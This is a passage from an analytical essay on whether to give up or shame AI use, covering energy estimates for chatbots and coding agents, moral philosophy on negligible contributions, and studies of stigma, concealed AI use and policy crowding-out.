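The total of 155 TWh is also out of date. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in the previous year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 232 TWh, and the same boycott would then save 0.2% of it. The total is also uncertain because some AI runs in ordinary data centres. The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, while S&P Global's estimate is about 60% higher, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining.

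In Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), the business-school lecturer Matthew Roling estimates that a single query emits about five grams of carbon dioxide, far more than the other published figures. At the average carbon intensity of the American grid, that implies nearly 15 Wh, which looks much too high for a short text prompt. But even at five grams per query, 20 prompts a day would emit about 37 kg a year, or 0.2% of the 20 tons that Roling gives for the average American, so the conclusion about one person's chatbot use would not change.

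### The demand that takes its place

The share not replaced is the least certain of the four numbers, and it may now be close to zero. The IEA reports that a shortage of memory for AI chips could last until at least late 2027, and that data centres in many places wait five to ten years for a grid connection. Developers want more computing than they can get. If some customers leave, a developer can use the spare chips to serve others, give longer answers or train new models. If other demand replaces nine-tenths of the lost use, the 100 million quitters save 0.044 TWh, about 0.03% of the 2025 total.

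The share could rise over several years. The IEA expects data centres to need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. They have to borrow or raise money from investors, who care about future revenue. A lasting loss of customers could make investors cautious, and companies might then build less. If so, cancelling a paid subscription should matter more than deleting a free account.

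People who give up AI also create some replacement demand themselves. A person who goes back to a search engine may get an AI-written summary above the results. If a programmer refuses to use an AI agent, a colleague may run the same task on one.

### Electricity for agents

The calculation changes a great deal for agents. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, measured his own use of the coding agent Claude Code for *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. In those calls, the model processed 3.2 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

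About 0.4% of those tokens were text that the model wrote. About 96% came from the agent re-reading its stored record of the work at every step. Re-reading a stored token takes much less energy than processing a new one, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much, because companies charge about 10% of the price, and tested values from 1% to 25%.

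His best estimate for the eight weeks was 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. His median session used about 0.6 kWh, a thousand times Epoch AI's figure for a chatbot prompt. He averaged 3.0 kWh a day, which would come to about 1,100 kWh in a year, as much as 250 people would use by each sending a chatbot 20 prompts a day.

Other estimates for agents are lower, but still far above those for chatbots. Couch (2026), a software developer who often runs two or three agents at once, put the median session at 41 Wh and the median day at 1.3 kWh in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie calculated that a hypothetical heavy user who gives an agent 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each would use 2.4 kWh a day. Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST found that some agent queries use up to 136.5 times as much energy as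 a chatbot query, according to Parolari (2026), in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*.

The table repeats the calculation with these figures. Every row supposes the same use on all 365 days of the year and no replacement.

| Who quits | Energy per person per day | Energy per person per year | Total saved per year | Share of 155 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million chatbot users, 20 prompts a day | 0.012 kWh | 4.4 kWh | 0.44 TWh | 0.3% |
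| 1 million agent users like Couch | 1.3 kWh | 470 kWh | 0.47 TWh | 0.3% |
| 1 million agent users like the one Ritchie imagined | 2.4 kWh | 880 kWh | 0.88 TWh | 0.6% |
| 1 million agent users like Hausfather | 3.0 kWh | 1,100 kWh | 1.1 TWh | 0.7% |
| 100 million people, one session a day at Hausfather's median | 0.6 kWh | 220 kWh | 22 TWh | 14% |

A million heavy users of agents could therefore save as much by giving up AI as 100 million chatbot users could, or more. The last row shows what might happen if agents became as common as chatbots, not what is happening in 2026. Hausfather thinks people like him use far more than most.

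Hausfather's median session used about 15 times as much energy as Couch's, but the two mostly agree about energy per token. Couch's median session had 24 calls and about 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's had more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of Hausfather's three methods borrowed Couch's conversion factors. Couch derived them from an Epoch AI estimate for an older OpenAI model and from Anthropic's prices, and called the result "napkin math".

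People who use agents can also reduce the harm per use without quitting. Hausfather now sends simple tasks to smaller models, which he estimates use five to seven times less energy per token. He still doubts that restraint by a few heavy users will noticeably change the total.

### Small shares and large totals

Andy Masley, a former physics teacher, has made the best-known case that nobody should feel guilty about using a chatbot. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley estimates that one prompt causes 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, including those from cooling, idle chips, training and making the hardware. That is about 1/150,000 of what the average American emits in a day. By the same estimate, taking a flight to Europe causes as much carbon dioxide emissions as ten million prompts.

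Masley also responds to the objection that small amounts add up, pointing out that emissions from everything else add up too. If chatbots account for a hundred-thousandth of each person's emissions, they account for about a hundred-thousandth of everyone's combined emissions. A campaign to change people's habits should therefore focus on those that produce a large part of the total, such as flying or eating meat.

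Masley also argues that reading a chatbot's replies takes up time that people might otherwise spend driving or playing a video game, both of which use more energy. Someone who chats all day may therefore even lower their emissions.

Masley is right about ordinary chatbot use. By the calculation above, someone who sends 20 prompts a day causes about 1.5 kg of carbon dioxide emissions a year at the American grid's average carbon intensity. Masley reached the same conclusion in a later post, *A plug for a tool I made*, using figures from EcoLogits, a group more critical of AI's environmental effects. The post calls the question of personal chatbot use settled and urges people to focus on data centres and cleaner electricity.

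Agents weaken the case in two ways. The first is that they use much more energy than ordinary prompts. According to Hausfather, a calculator that Masley published in June 2026 estimates that an agent session of 100,000 tokens on a large model uses about 459 Wh, roughly as much as 1,500 ordinary prompts. Hausfather's own use would cause about 370 kg of carbon dioxide emissions a year, which is roughly 2% of the average American's emissions and about half of one passenger's emissions on a round-trip flight between San Francisco and New York. Ritchie similarly judges heavy agent use to be too small to transform a person's footprint, but not negligible.

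Agents also undermine the argument about time. A person can read only so many chatbot replies in an hour, but an agent can work while its owner is driving. The IEA notes that agents may run continuously without anyone waiting for an answer. Their electricity use then adds to that of whatever the owner is doing, and the number of hours in a day no longer limits it.

Even where each person's share is tiny, the total can be large. If 155 TWh were divided equally among the world's eight billion people, each would get about 19 kWh a year, little more than the average European Union resident's share of electricity use for one day. Yet the total is about a third of what Germany generates in a year. Masley's reasoning about shares shows that using chatbots less does little to reduce a personal footprint. It can't show whether the total does serious damage, which depends on the absolute amount and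 on where the electricity comes from.

Location matters because data centres cluster, so the global average understates their load in some places. They use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but about 5% in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

Questions typed into chatbots also account for little of AI's electricity use. The IEA supposed that the world sends chatbots ten billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches, and allowed a generous 1 Wh for each, which comes to about 3.65 TWh a year. Ritchie calculated that this is only about 2% of the 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres. Companies don't disclose where the other 98% goes. Training, video generation, agents and business software account for some of it. Ritchie's best guess is that the largest part runs AI that people hardly notice, such as search summaries, social media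 feeds, advertising and translation.

This limits what a chatbot boycott could save. If everyone stopped asking chatbots questions, and nothing replaced the demand, AI data centres would still use about 98% as much electricity as they do now. A 1% improvement in those data centres' efficiency would save 1.55 TWh, three and a half times as much as 100 million people quitting. Efficiency standards, which a later section covers, aim at savings of that kind. But although the energy efficiency of AI chips has risen about 150-fold since 2016, total use has grown, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. Hausfather thinks the source of the electricity matters most, since largely clean power would cut the emissions from his own use by about 90%.

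### Whether a negligible contribution can be wrong

The fact that a saving is small doesn't settle whether a person has any duty to make it. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly in the cases of climate change and meat-eating, where one person's choice seems to make no difference.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asks whether it is wrong to drive a car that burns a lot of fuel on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He argues that global warming will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and that one drive could never cause it. He considers a long series of moral principles that might forbid the drive and concludes that none does. He thinks it is better not to waste fuel, but that the serious obligation is to get governments to act. He says environmentalists should therefore put pressure on governments that are failing to act rather than on Sunday drivers.

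One objection is that people can do wrong even when their help isn't needed. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines five people pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, when three would be enough. A sixth who joins in does wrong. He explains that the sixth person intends the harm and does something unusual, whereas the Sunday driver does neither. The point about intention is fair, and would also excuse most chatbot users, who don't intend harm. The point about unusual acts is weaker, because being common doesn't make a harmful practice innocent.

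Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, attacks the assumption that one person's choice has no effect. Suppose a shop's supplier orders goods in lots of 1,000, and places a new order each time it has sold 1,000. Out of every thousand buyers, 999 change nothing. The other one triggers an order for 1,000 items. A buyer who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that person, so the expected effect of buying one item is:

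1/1,000 × 1,000 items = 1 item

On average, then, the purchase has the same effect as if the supplier had ordered one item for each buyer. The same goes for computing. If a company installed one more server for every 1,000 customers, and each server used 4,400 kWh a year, a customer who left would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 4,400 kWh a year and would otherwise save nothing. The expected saving would be 4.4 kWh a year.

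Kagan's argument justifies using averages in the formula, but it doesn't make them any bigger. It gives the chatbot user a reason to quit, which is to save about 4.4 kWh a year, and this must be weighed against the chatbot's benefits. For Hausfather, the same argument gives a reason 250 times as strong.

Mark Budolfson (2019), in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism*, replies that the chance of triggering a change is often far lower than Kagan supposes. Real supply chains hold spare stock, waste some of what they produce and adjust their orders only occasionally. Suppose the supplier orders once a month and rounds up to the next thousand. If monthly sales always fall between 40,300 and 40,700, it orders 41,000 items every time, whatever one buyer does. If one buyer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the order by 1,000 items, the expected effect falls to a hundredth of an item.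 A chain of several such suppliers could absorb even more.

Kagan's side has a good answer. If a large enough fall in sales would reduce the orders, then some buyers must be close to a tipping point, and the effect of their choices must be much larger than average. Buyers who don't know how close they are can't assume that they are far from it. Budolfson's reply therefore needs evidence about the particular product. Some exists for AI, because developers are short of chips and have other uses for any that customers free up. The fourth number in the formula, the share of use not replaced, is low when a supply chain absorbs small changes in this way.

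Julia Nefsky (2017), in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, argues that whether an act makes a difference isn't all that matters, because an act can help without making one. She uses a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which 10,000 people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, yet the people who pour in water plainly help relieve the men's thirst. On Nefsky's account, an act can help bring about a result if it could be part of what causes it, and if the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

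Nefsky's second condition is useful for judging a boycott. Giving up chatbots barely meets it if the aim is to end the strain that AI puts on power grids, because nearly all of the demand comes from other sources and the strain would continue even if everyone took part. If the aim is to make one company change a policy, each customer who leaves can help, provided the company might give way if enough of them left. Each person who supports a rule on data centres can also help if the rule might otherwise fail for lack of support. However, her account doesn't establish how strong these reasons are, so people with limited time still have to decide which action would do the most good.

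### Harms that the formula can't measure

The formula works when harm rises in proportion to use and every use does about the same damage. Electricity roughly meets these conditions when averaged over a whole country, but less so in a single neighbourhood. In Memphis, Tennessee, levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near a data centre after the AI company xAI installed gas turbines to power it. A kilowatt-hour from those turbines does the neighbours more harm than one from a distant wind farm.

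The effect on electricity bills is even harder to calculate. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Ostrovsky reports that some industry observers instead blame poor forecasts of demand. Between 2020 and 2025, states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average. If prices depend on forecasts and on who pays for new power lines, nobody can calculate a customer's effect on them from watt-hours alone.

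You can't sensibly multiply the amount of use by a harm per use for copied artwork, invented citations or teenagers' dependence on companion chatbots, because the amount of use is a poor guide to the damage. For example, an invented citation harms a lawyer's client just as much however many other lawyers use AI carefully.

Someone who gives up AI may also persuade friends to do the same, or may annoy them without persuading them. The formula can count friends who follow among the people who quit, but only once somebody has found out how many there are.

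## Whether shaming and persuasion change what people do

People who are attacked for using AI may stop, hide their use, or continue and resent the critic. Only stopping reduces the harm. Hiding is easy to mistake for stopping, because researchers and campaigners mostly learn about AI use by asking users, who don't always tell the truth when they feel ashamed.

### The social penalty for using AI

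There is good evidence of stigma against AI users at work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each one. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool. In the second, 1,215 people rated fictional employees who had received help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated AI users lazier, less competent and less diligent, whatever the employee's age, sex or job.

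The other two experiments showed that the penalty depends on who is judging and on the task. When 1,718 people played hiring managers, those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to choose candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI. The penalty may therefore fade as more people use AI.

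*New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, a 2026 study by the workplace software company Atlassian, found a similar penalty. In its experiment, 961 American office workers rated the same email from the same imaginary colleague. Those who learned that AI had helped with it were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project. But the stigma of seeming lazy almost vanished among participants whose own teams celebrated AI.

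Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) offered one group a bonus for counting emojis, sometimes with the option to look up an AI model's answer. They then gave 491 other people in the UK 40 pence each to keep or spend on destroying the counters' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five and earned the spender nothing. On average, these people destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for every task. People in such games often destroy some money without provocation, so AI use may not explain all of the 36%, but the amount destroyed rose steadily with the number of tasks done by AI.

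These experiments measured opinions, punishments and, in one case, what people expected to disclose, but none measured whether the stigma made anyone use AI less.

### Whether people stop

The best evidence on actual use comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog 2026). In July 2025, the economist David Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the job site Upwork to sort images into categories. The workers made an initial choice, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide which 30% of them were offered more work at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

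Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was private and in 26.2% when it was visible, a drop of about 14%. Accuracy also fell, from 79.1% when reliance was private to 76.4% when it was visible. Almog had told all the workers that the evaluator was told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task, so following good advice should have helped them. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew of their strong track records didn't remove the effect.

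The workers' fear was reasonable. When Almog later asked some of them to rate one another, with pay that depended only on accuracy, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog found that people ignored good AI advice even when other people's opinions had no effect on their pay.

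So stigma can reduce AI use, not just disclosure of it. But even with a better-paid job at stake, the workers cut their reliance on AI by only about a seventh, and only when an evaluator could see exactly what they did. Almog thinks the effect may be larger in real workplaces, where workers are less sure what their bosses value. But a boss usually can't see a chatbot on an employee's own phone. Almog studied concern about looking incompetent, not moral shame about harm to artists or the climate, so a moral campaign could have a stronger or weaker effect.

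### Whether people hide

Students seem to hide much of their AI use. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago surveyed 338 undergraduates for *Underreporting of AI use*. About 60% of the students said they used AI themselves, but respondents estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The two figures should be close if everyone answered honestly and judged their peers correctly. In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*.

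There are other explanations. The Hechinger Report notes that students may overestimate their peers' use because they see AI on so many screens. It also describes the 90% as the share who believed that the *average* student uses AI. If students understood the question that way, they could all have answered truthfully, since the average student does use AI when 60% of students do.

Interviews show more clearly how people hide their AI use, but not how common hiding is. Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck in a Spiral*, interviewed 19 American computing students, who described switching tabs when a professor walked past or dimming their screens. One student who used ChatGPT in class also admitted to silently judging classmates who did the same. Many felt bad about using AI even when the course allowed it, but they often kept using it despite their shame. *Intimacy as Service, Harm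 as Externality* (2026) found similar behaviour among users of AI companions. Those who recognised harms didn't stop, and stigma made it harder for them to discuss the harms with anyone outside the community of users.

Surveys differ on how many workers hide their use of AI. In a survey of 48,340 people by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees admitted to hiding it and presenting AI's work as their own, according to Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI*. A 2025 report by the software company Ivanti put the share of AI users who kept it secret from their employers at 32%. In Atlassian's 2026 survey of 1,006 American office workers, nearly 80% said they were open about it. The surveys covered different countries and used different questions.

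Not everyone who hides AI use is ashamed of it. Among workers in Ivanti's report who hid their use, 36% liked having a "secret advantage", 27% didn't want people to question their abilities, and 24% mentioned the public's negative view of AI (eMarketer, *AI at work*). Fear of losing a job matters too. In a Deloitte survey of 25,000 British workers, 63% had used AI at work and the same share worried that their manager might think AI could do their job (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews with professionals and found that they often let AI hide how little they knew or how little effort they had made, with few apparent qualms, but were much more protective of their own voice and their ability to stand behind the work.

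Hidden use of AI can do more damage than open use. A lawyer who hides their use of a chatbot, for example, can't easily ask a colleague to check its citations. Almost one in ten of Deloitte's respondents had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. The security firm Cyberhaven, which tracks how data moves through hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts, and that almost 40% of AI interactions involved sensitive data.

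### Whether people resent the critic

People resent moral criticism in other fields, but there is less evidence about whether they resent AI's critics. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2012) asked meat-eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word. In a second study, meat-eaters rated vegetarians lower if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them. The vegetarians hadn't criticised anyone, so people who criticise others openly would probably get a worse reception.

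Shaming can also hurt people who have done what the critics wanted. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, people who reported that they had not used AI lost more money than people whom the researchers had observed not using it. The people punishing them apparently suspected that some of them were lying. If honest abstainers get punished anyway, they have less reason to abstain. The singer Olivia Rodrigo had to prove that her video was made without AI, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments.

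Loud complaints that everyone is using AI may encourage more people to use it. The Hechinger Report compares this with drinking at American colleges, where students tend to overestimate how much their peers drink. More than 25 years ago, colleges began to worry that warnings about binge drinking made it seem normal. Many started to publicise that most students drink moderately, and some health officials say that students then reported less heavy drinking. Critics of AI can't use the same approach in groups where most people do use AI.

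### Persuasion without payment

Researchers have tested persuasion far more often on climate-related behaviour than on AI use. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies, most of them randomised trials. Researchers in these studies tried to get people to save energy or water, drive less, recycle or eat less meat, without paying them or imposing a rule.

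Before any correction, the average effect was *d* = −0.093. *d* is the average of the group that received the measure minus the average of the group that didn't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. A negative value here means less environmental harm. If households' monthly electricity use had a standard deviation of 100 kWh, an effect of −0.093 would mean that households that received the measure used 9.3 kWh less per month, on average, than those that didn't.

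Even this small effect could come from publication bias, the preference of journals for successful results, which also inflated the published results for nudges. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so small studies with weak results tend to go unpublished. The results here are consistent with this bias. Studies with fewer than 100 people in each group had an average effect of −0.335, while those with more than 500 had an average of −0.028.

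Hardaker and colleagues combined many statistical models of this bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The corrected average effect was zero, with a Bayes factor of 63.5, meaning that the data were 63.5 times as probable if the average effect was zero as if it was not. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be about 98% sure that the average is zero.

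The table gives the results for all the measures and for the types closest to what an AI campaign might try. A Bayes factor above 1 is evidence for no effect, and one below 1 is evidence for an effect.

| Type of measure | Estimates | *d* before correction | *d* after correction | Bayes factor for zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | −0.093 | 0.000 | 63.5 |
| Information | 53 | −0.048 | −0.001 | 29.5 |
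| Comparison with other people | 32 | −0.077 | −0.008 | 7.2 |
| Appeals | 10 | −0.266 | −0.019 | 5.5 |
| Nudges | 11 | −0.352 | −0.169 | 0.6 |

The result depends heavily on the method of correction. Nearly all the weight went to a model that relates each study's effect to its margin of error and estimates what a study with no error would find. This model treats the larger effects in small studies as bias, but small studies might really work better, perhaps because their organisers can give each household more attention. When Hardaker and colleagues used only models of which results get published, the average was −0.064 and the Bayes factor 0.776. Someone who started at even odds would then put the chance of a zero effect at about 44%, which is too close to even to settle whether there is an effect.

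The effects also varied around the average, and a few measures may work. Nudges, which include changes to defaults, did better than information or appeals. None of these categories is public shaming, so the analysis can't show that shaming fails. It does suggest that organizers who politely ask people to use AI less should expect little effect unless a large trial of their own campaign shows otherwise. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a study would need at least 40,100 participants to detect an effect of −0.028 reliably.

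### Clothes and flights

Shoppers often say they care how companies make their clothes but don't act on it when they buy. The online fashion retailer Zalando surveyed 2,500 young Europeans for its 2021 report *It Takes Two*. About 60% said transparency was important to them, but only 20% actively looked for such information when shopping. Both figures are self-reported, so the real gap could be wider.

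Sales data suggest that some of the concern is sincere. The political scientists Hainmueller and Hiscox (2012), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, tested labels about fair labour standards in 111 Banana Republic outlet stores. The labels raised sales of a more expensive women's item by about 14% but had no clear effect on cheaper goods. Responding to a label is much easier than giving something up, because the shopper still gets the clothes.

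Sweden seems to offer a better example of shame changing what people do. Around 2018, Swedes began to talk of *flygskam*, or "flight shame", and in a 2019 survey for the environmental group WWF, 23% said they had avoided flying in the past year to reduce their effect on the climate. Swedavia, the state company that runs ten of the country's airports, counted about 40 million passengers in 2019, 4% fewer than in 2018. Domestic passengers fell by 9% and international ones by 2%.

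But much else changed at about the same time. Sweden had introduced a tax on air tickets in April 2018, the krona was weak, the economy was slowing, and a pilots' strike at the airline SAS grounded thousands of flights in spring 2019. Swedavia listed the climate debate as only one of several causes. Shame could explain why domestic flights fell more, since Swedes could take a train instead, but so could the tax, which was a larger share of a cheap domestic fare. The pandemic then emptied the airports, so nobody could see whether the shame would last. Even if shame caused the whole decline, it cut flights by only 4% in a country where the campaign was unusually strong.

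### When shame works

Smoking is the best example for those who defend shaming. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and under 12% did in 2022, and over that period smoking went from normal to something many people look down on. In *Effect of Increased Social Unacceptability of Cigarette Smoking on Reduction in Cigarette Consumption*, Alamar and Glantz (2006) compared American states and estimated that if the whole country disapproved of smoking as much as California did, people would smoke 15% fewer cigarettes, about the same reduction as from a tax rise of $1.17 a packet.

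Social disapproval was only one of the pressures on smokers. Governments also taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors, and those bans helped make smoking in company seem rude. A comparison between states therefore can't fully separate the effect of the norm from that of the laws. Smoking is also hard to hide, since it leaves a smell and sends people outside, whereas a colleague may not notice that a text was written by AI.

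Jennifer Jacquet, an environmental social scientist, defends shame but would aim it mainly at institutions. In *Is Shame Necessary?* (2015), she distinguishes guilt, which depends on a person's own conscience, from shame, which depends on an audience. She thinks environmentalists relied too much on guilt, which led them to sell greener products to a minority of conscientious shoppers while most of the damage continued. A company can be shamed because it has a reputation, even though it has no conscience, and its conduct can matter more than that of millions of customers.

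Jacquet also sets conditions for effective shaming. The audience should care about the offence and trust whoever exposes it. The offender should depart widely from what people expect, be unlikely to face formal punishment, and care what the audience thinks. Campaigners should direct shaming where the benefits would be greatest and carry it out carefully. One of her examples is California's public list of its largest tax debtors. The state writes to people before it publishes their names, so they can avoid exposure by paying.

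*Shame and honour drive cooperation* (Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues, 2011) supports part of this argument. In its experiment, students played a game in groups of six and could each give money to a common pool. Students who knew that the two least generous players would have to reveal themselves to the group gave about 50% more than those who stayed anonymous. But the players were individuals rather than companies, and the computer recorded every contribution. As in Almog's experiment, shame changed behaviour when people couldn't hide what they did.

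Jacquet's conditions explain why an ordinary chatbot user is a poor target for shaming. The user's contribution to the harm is tiny, the offence is common, and critics often can't prove it. A developer that breaks a public promise about artists' consent or a data centre's emissions is a much better target if someone can document the breach. The main objection is Dash's claim that technology firms have already planned for shame. This objection is strongest against general contempt for AI, which gives a company nothing specific to fix. A campaign with a named target and a demand is closer to an organised boycott, which a later section covers.

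### Signs that use has gone out of sight

A campaigner can check whether shaming has reduced AI use or only hidden it. It helps to compare people who met the campaign with similar people who didn't, because AI use is rising quickly and could hide a real effect. These results would suggest hiding:

- **People admit to less use, but the records don't change.** Useful records include network traffic, subscriptions and the number of prompts. Researchers should use totals for a whole group, so that nobody has to identify individual users.
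- **Use moves to personal accounts and phones.** A fall on an employer's own system proves little if visits to outside chatbots rise.
- **Answers about other people stop matching answers about oneself.** If students' reports of their own use fall after a campaign while their estimates of classmates' use stay the same, many are probably hiding it. A gap that existed before the campaign is weaker evidence. Where employers reward AI use, the bias may run the other way, a possibility raised in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*.
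- **An indirect question finds more users than a direct one.** In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I used AI for this assignment". Everyone reports only how many are true. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.5, about half the students used AI, though none has had to admit it. Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found almost three times as much AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates with this method as with direct questions.
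- **The work stays the same.** People who really give up a useful tool usually take longer, produce less or make different mistakes, as Almog's workers did when their accuracy fell. If a design studio's staff all say they have stopped using AI but still deliver as many drafts in as little time, they have probably just stopped mentioning it.

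## Whether a focus on individuals weakens support for regulation

Shaming users could do damage even if it doesn't change how anyone uses AI. People who hear that users are to blame may become less willing to support rules for AI companies. Maitra and colleagues warn of this crowding out.

The claim is about cause and effect, so a one-time survey can't test it. People who recycle and eat less meat also tend to support climate policy, but concern about the climate could explain both. Researchers need experiments, or surveys that follow the same people over time. Most of the research has been on climate change.

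A focus on individuals could weaken support for regulation in at least three ways. People have limited attention, so thinking about light bulbs leaves them less time to think about power stations. They may feel that they have already done enough and resent a rule that requires more. Or they may come to hold individuals responsible for the problem, which makes a rule for companies seem irrelevant. The remedy depends on the cause. Mentioning the rule in the same message should help if the problem is attention, but it won't placate people who think they have already done their share.

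### Experiments that found crowding out

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan urged its people to save electricity. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes how Seth Werfel, a graduate student at Stanford University, used this campaign to test crowding out. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan and asked how much they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half also received a checklist of ways to save energy and ticked the ones they practised. Those who got the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax.

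Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes showed the largest increase in opposition to government action. A list with only one very easy action had no effect. Both results suggest that people felt they had done enough. But ticking a box to say that recycling was important also made people 15% less likely to support the tax, even though they were only stating an opinion, not reporting any effort. The checklist also just reminded people of what they already did, and didn't lead anyone to save energy.

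Offering an easy measure can also reduce support for a harder one. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, discusses American research on a carbon tax and a green default, which would put households on renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 70% of participants chose to introduce the tax when it was the only measure on offer. When they could introduce the tax, the default, both or neither, 55% chose the tax, alone or with the default. In another experiment, which described the tax as more painful, adding the green default cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. Adding a default for pension savings instead left support at 44%, so the drop wasn't simply due to reluctance to introduce two policies at once.

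Participants generally, and wrongly, thought the default was at least as effective as the tax. In a further experiment, 60% supported the tax after considering the default. Support for the tax rose to 72% when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve, while support for the default hardly changed. These experiments are good evidence that a weak measure can reduce support for a strong one. They are less direct evidence about moral blame, since a government default doesn't involve blaming anyone.

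*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested attention and responsibility more directly. In two preregistered experiments with 1,800 people in total, some participants learned about measures aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others learned about taxes and mandates. The topics were climate change, retirement savings and public health. The first group was more likely to propose measures aimed at individuals, and to hold individuals rather than organisations responsible for solving the problem. In the second experiment, they were also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

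The donation result matters because it reflects a choice about money rather than an opinion. But comparing these two groups can't show whether the first message reduced interest in reform or the second increased it.

Accurate advice about personal choices can have a similar side effect. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) taught some of their 3,895 American participants which of 21 lifestyle changes reduce emissions most. A control group read an extract from *Great Expectations*. Before and after, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how far they could commit to each change and to five other actions, including voting for candidates who favour climate policy and joining a march.

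Average commitment to those five actions fell by 0.9 points in the control group, 2.1 points among people who only read the information, and 2.7 points among those who first had to guess the ranking. The lessons therefore caused an extra fall of 1.2 to 1.8 points. They contained nothing about voting or marching, and this omission may have made such actions seem less worthwhile.

That drop is small, but a vote can do far more for the climate than a lifestyle change. Stanford University cites an estimate that one vote in a recent Canadian election could do more than 20 times as much for the climate as skipping a long flight. At that rate, a campaign that persuaded 100 people to skip a flight would have no net benefit if it also lost five such votes. However, the estimate comes from a single election, and a lower score on a commitment scale doesn't necessarily mean a lost vote.

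Rural New Zealanders reacted in much the same way. Researchers surveyed 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks", small rural properties not run as commercial farms. Some first read about the importance of individual action on energy and waste. According to Manaaki Whenua's *Crowding out*, this lowered their support for climate policy, especially among people who worried more about the climate. An environmental campaign is likely to reach those people.

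### Studies that found little or none

Who pays for a rule can affect support for it much more than reminding people of their own green habits. In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) ran a test similar to Werfel's with 3,182 American adults. Some participants read that a carbon tax would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, while others read that polluting industries would have to pay. Ticking a checklist of green habits lowered support for the consumer version by 0.16 standard deviations and had no clear effect on support for the industry version. Describing the tax as a charge on industry raised support by 0.98 standard deviations, about six times the effect of the checklist.

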